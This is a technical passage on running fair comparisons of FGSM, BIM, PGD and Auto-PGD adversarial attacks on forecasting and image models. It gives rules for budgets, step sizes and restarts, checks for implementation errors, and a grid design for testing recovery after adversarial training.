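The following procedure works for forecasters and classifiers:

1. Use one ε for all three attacks, and state it in the data's own units as well as in scaled ones (for example, 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.8 °C). With unequal budgets, an attack can win just because it may change the data more.
2. Give every attack the same loss and the same target value. A forecasting attack can measure error against the true value, the model's own forecast or a value the attacker chooses, as *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) sets out. With squared error and the model's own forecast as the target, PGD wins only because of its random start.
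3. Choose the step size and the number of steps so that Kα is at least 2ε, the distance from one edge of the permitted range to the other. Twenty steps of ε/4 are more than enough. With a shorter reach, a strong attack can look weak.
4. Return the most damaging input from the whole run, including the starting point. Otherwise, later steps can undo an earlier success.
5. Run PGD from several random starts and keep the worst result for each input, so that one unlucky start doesn't count against the method.
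6. Try step sizes from about ε/10 to 2ε, and keep doubling K until the damage stops rising. A single setting may happen to suit one attack better than another.
7. Repeat the comparison at several budgets, scaling α with ε, and plot damage against ε. A single budget can hide a change of winner.
8. Publish ε, α, K and the number of restarts for every result. Without them, readers can't tell a stronger method from a more generous setting.

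The fourth rule often requires changing standard software. The usual PGD code returns the last input it tried, so Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose a wrapper around the attack that stores the best input so far. The developers of Sabre, an image defence, relied on the same flaw to answer a critic who objected that iterative attacks should have beaten single-step ones in their tests. Their reply, reproduced in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), was that this would hold only if the attacks stopped perturbing inputs that the model already misclassified, which the usual implementations don't do.

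For the fifth rule, it matters whether the evaluator takes the worst case before or after averaging. Suppose two PGD runs produce errors of 0.09 and 0.03 on one window, and 0.03 and 0.09 on another. Each run averages 0.06, but the worst errors on each window average 0.09. Carlini and colleagues also recommend this per-input calculation across different attacks. That measures the model's vulnerability, but to rank the attacks, an evaluator should combine only restarts of the same attack. If overlapping windows must share one change per reading, the evaluator has to choose one restart for the whole series instead of one per window.

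Pintor and colleagues also give a numerical test for the sixth rule. They track the best loss found so far and treat an attack as unfinished if its last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. If an attack raises a forecaster's loss from 0.05 to 0.19, its last ten steps should account for less than 0.0014 of that increase.

An attack that passes this test may still have missed the worst input, as BIM did on the ripple described earlier. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared iterative attacks with exact solutions on a very small image network. In many cases, the smallest change that fooled the network was 30% or 40% smaller than the best one the attacks found.

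Plotting damage against the budget ε gives another check. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses curves of accuracy against budget because they show a classifier's robustness more fully than accuracy at a single budget. A larger budget permits every input that a smaller one does, so the worst possible damage can't fall as ε grows. If the damage from BIM or PGD falls, the search is failing, but a fall in FGSM's damage may just mean that its single step has overshot, as in the hill example.

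### Checking the code

BIM with K = 1, α = ε and no random start must return exactly the same altered window as FGSM. A difference points to a mistake in the clipping, the scaling or the sign of the loss.

The largest change to any reading must not exceed ε. On a nearly linear model, it should equal ε if BIM has enough steps. The three-weight forecaster from the worked example is a convenient test case because the correct result of each step is known.

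PGD's random start should also be checked. Before the first step, the average size of the change to the input should be about ε/2. This check would have shown that the random starts in Han's experiments covered only 1% of the budget.

Each new step must also add to the *current* window. The BIM algorithm that Mode and Hoque print appears to get this wrong. It computes the gradient at the altered window X′, but then sets

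X′ = X + η, where η = α · sign(gradient at X′)

Here X is the original series, so every pass discards the previous steps. The update should read X′ = X′ + η.

If implemented exactly as printed, the algorithm could never move a reading by more than α. In Mode and Hoque's experiments, α was 0.001 and the budget was 0.2, so 200 steps would use only 0.5% of the budget, and the damage would be the same at every budget above 0.001.

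Their results don't fit that. BIM did more damage than FGSM on every model, and its damage grew with the budget. They also describe BIM as adding its perturbations iteratively. So their code probably added each step to the current window, and the mistake is likely only in the printed algorithm. They made the code public, so a reader could check this.

Anyone who implements BIM from the printed version could still get a false result. On the three-weight forecaster, the attack would stop at (0.55, 0.55, 0.75), with an error of 0.12 instead of 0.19. The test with K = 1 would miss the mistake, because the current window and the original are the same at the first step. The check on the largest change would catch it, because that change would be α instead of ε.

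The same mistake can have the same effect as a smaller budget. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, it would make BIM move each reading a third as far as FGSM does. Galib and Bashyal found roughly that gap in damage on electricity use, but unequal budgets would explain it just as well, so it isn't evidence of a coding error.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD follows several of these rules automatically, and the user chooses only the number of steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the method.

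The first step has size 2ε, so every reading with a nonzero gradient reaches an edge of its permitted range, wherever it starts. Each later step moves 75% of the way to the point an ordinary PGD step would reach, then adds 25% of the previous move as momentum.

At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack has a long period of large steps before it starts to refine the result. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

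- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving, it returns to the best input found so far and continues from there. This breaks the cycles that can trap fixed-step PGD.

When Auto-PGD starts at the original window, its first step produces the same input as FGSM, because clipping cuts the change from 2ε to ε. Auto-PGD keeps that input unless it finds one with a higher loss, so its final loss can't be lower than FGSM's. On the ripple, its first step would reach the edge of the budget, where the loss is 1.00. It would stay there because the gradient points outwards, and so miss the higher peak inside the budget. With a random start, Auto-PGD might find that peak, but its final loss could also be lower than FGSM's.

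Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 classifiers, but the gain was often small. The classifiers' average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often did best.

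*Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues, 2023) adapts Auto-PGD to forecasting. It replaces classification confidence with the forecasting loss and minimises the distance between the forecast and a target the attacker chooses, which may be a higher or lower forecast, or one that stays below a limit. It keeps Auto-PGD's rules for halving the step size. To raise the forecast error instead, an evaluator would use the true value as the target and maximise the loss.

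One study tested FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD on LSTMs that forecast Google's share price and household power use. It measured how far each attack shifted the distribution of forecast errors, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. At ε = 0.1, the statistics for PGD and Auto-PGD never differed by more than 0.004.

FGSM's results matched those of BIM and PGD to three decimals when the aim was to push share-price forecasts up or down. FGSM did worse when the aim was to keep the forecast below a limit, because a full-size step can overshoot a target close to the original forecast. Attacks with a chosen target therefore need a separate comparison from attacks that only try to increase the error.

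These results can't show whether adaptive steps help a forecasting attack. Govindarajulu and colleagues don't report PGD's step size or number of steps. Their printed formula for PGD also multiplies ε by the raw gradient instead of its sign, so it describes a different attack from the PGD discussed here.

### Recording the whole run

An evaluator can learn more by saving the loss and gradient after every step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* did this for a small convolutional network on clothing images, comparing an ordinary version with two versions trained against PGD, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. It recorded the loss, the cosine between successive gradients and the step at which each prediction first became wrong.

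The paper concludes that the loss is a poor guide to robustness from a comparison that mixes two attack budgets. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at ε = 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440) but very different accuracies at ε = 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%). At ε = 0.1, their accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses.

The gradient result is more useful. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust one, so gradient stability doesn't show whether a model is robust.

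The three networks differed most clearly in how many steps it took to make a prediction fail. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the network trained at 0.2 still classified many inputs correctly after all twenty. A forecaster doesn't predict classes, but an evaluator could record the first step at which its error doubles.

For time series, it would also help to record how often the gradient for each reading changes sign and how much of the perturbation budget that reading has used by the last step. This would show directly whether sign changes explain BIM's weak result on iTransformer.

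### Counting the cost

The number of gradient evaluations (steps multiplied by random starts) is a fairer measure of computation than running time, which depends on the hardware. Saving the best input adds little computation, because computing a gradient already involves computing the loss, and only the final input of each run needs an extra forward pass.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots an attack's success against the number of queries to the model. The same plot for FGSM, BIM and PGD would show whether more computation makes an attack more damaging. The computation used to tune the step size for BIM and PGD should be counted too, since FGSM has no step size to tune.

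A high step count doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so hundreds more may not make the attack any stronger.

### A grid for testing recovery

To test recovery, an evaluator should generate new adversarial inputs against each retrained model, using all three attacks. The evaluator could start with one LSTM and one CNN, and train four networks of each type from new random weights. One is trained on clean data alone, and each of the other three on clean data plus inputs from a different attack (FGSM, BIM or PGD). The table shows what each test would measure, and the evaluator fills it in once for each type of model.

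| Retrained on | Clean data | New FGSM | New BIM | New PGD | Frozen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | Ordinary error | Damage without a defence | Damage without a defence | Damage without a defence | Effect of transfer alone |
| Clean data and FGSM | Cost to ordinary forecasts | Resistance to the training attack | Resistance to more steps | Resistance to more steps and random starts | Resistance to old attacks |
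| Clean data and BIM | Cost to ordinary forecasts | Resistance to a single step | Resistance to the training attack | Resistance to random starts | Resistance to old attacks |
| Clean data and PGD | Cost to ordinary forecasts | Resistance to a single step | Resistance without a random start | Resistance to the training attack | Resistance to old attacks |

The frozen examples come from all three attacks on the original model, so each network has seven scores. Five repeats with different random seeds would require retraining 40 networks and would give 280 scores. They would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

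The training and test budgets should be equal throughout. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* gives a small grid of this kind for its image network under PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained at a budget of 0.1 lost nearly all its protection when the test budget doubled. In a recovery study that uses different budgets for training and testing, this effect could look like a difference between attacks.

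The evaluator should also retune the test attacks for each retrained network and regenerate the training inputs on the same schedule for FGSM, BIM and PGD. Training will still require different amounts of computation. With new inputs at every update, five-step BIM needs six gradients per update, five for the attack and one for the weights, while FGSM needs two.

With those conditions met, different outcomes would support different explanations of the 2023 recovery results.

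| Explanation | Outcome that would support it |
|---|---|
| Old attacks simply transfer poorly | The network retrained on clean data alone does nearly as well on frozen examples as the adversarially trained ones. |
| FGSM training causes gradient masking | The FGSM-trained network resists new FGSM attacks but not new BIM or PGD attacks. |
| FGSM inputs leak the answer | The FGSM-trained network does better on FGSM inputs than on clean data, and loses this advantage when the attack pushes each forecast in a random direction. |
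| PGD inputs are harder to resist | PGD leaves the most error, whichever attack the network trained on. |
| PGD training works less well | The PGD-trained network has the most error under all three attacks. |
| Random starts make PGD too varied to learn from | The PGD-trained network recovers less than the BIM-trained one, and the gap narrows when training includes more random starts for each window. |
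| Recurrent and convolutional models recover differently | The LSTM and CNN grids differ by more than repeated runs of the same model do. |

More than one explanation could be correct. Even a clear difference between the two grids would apply only to that LSTM and CNN until someone repeated the test on other designs and datasets.
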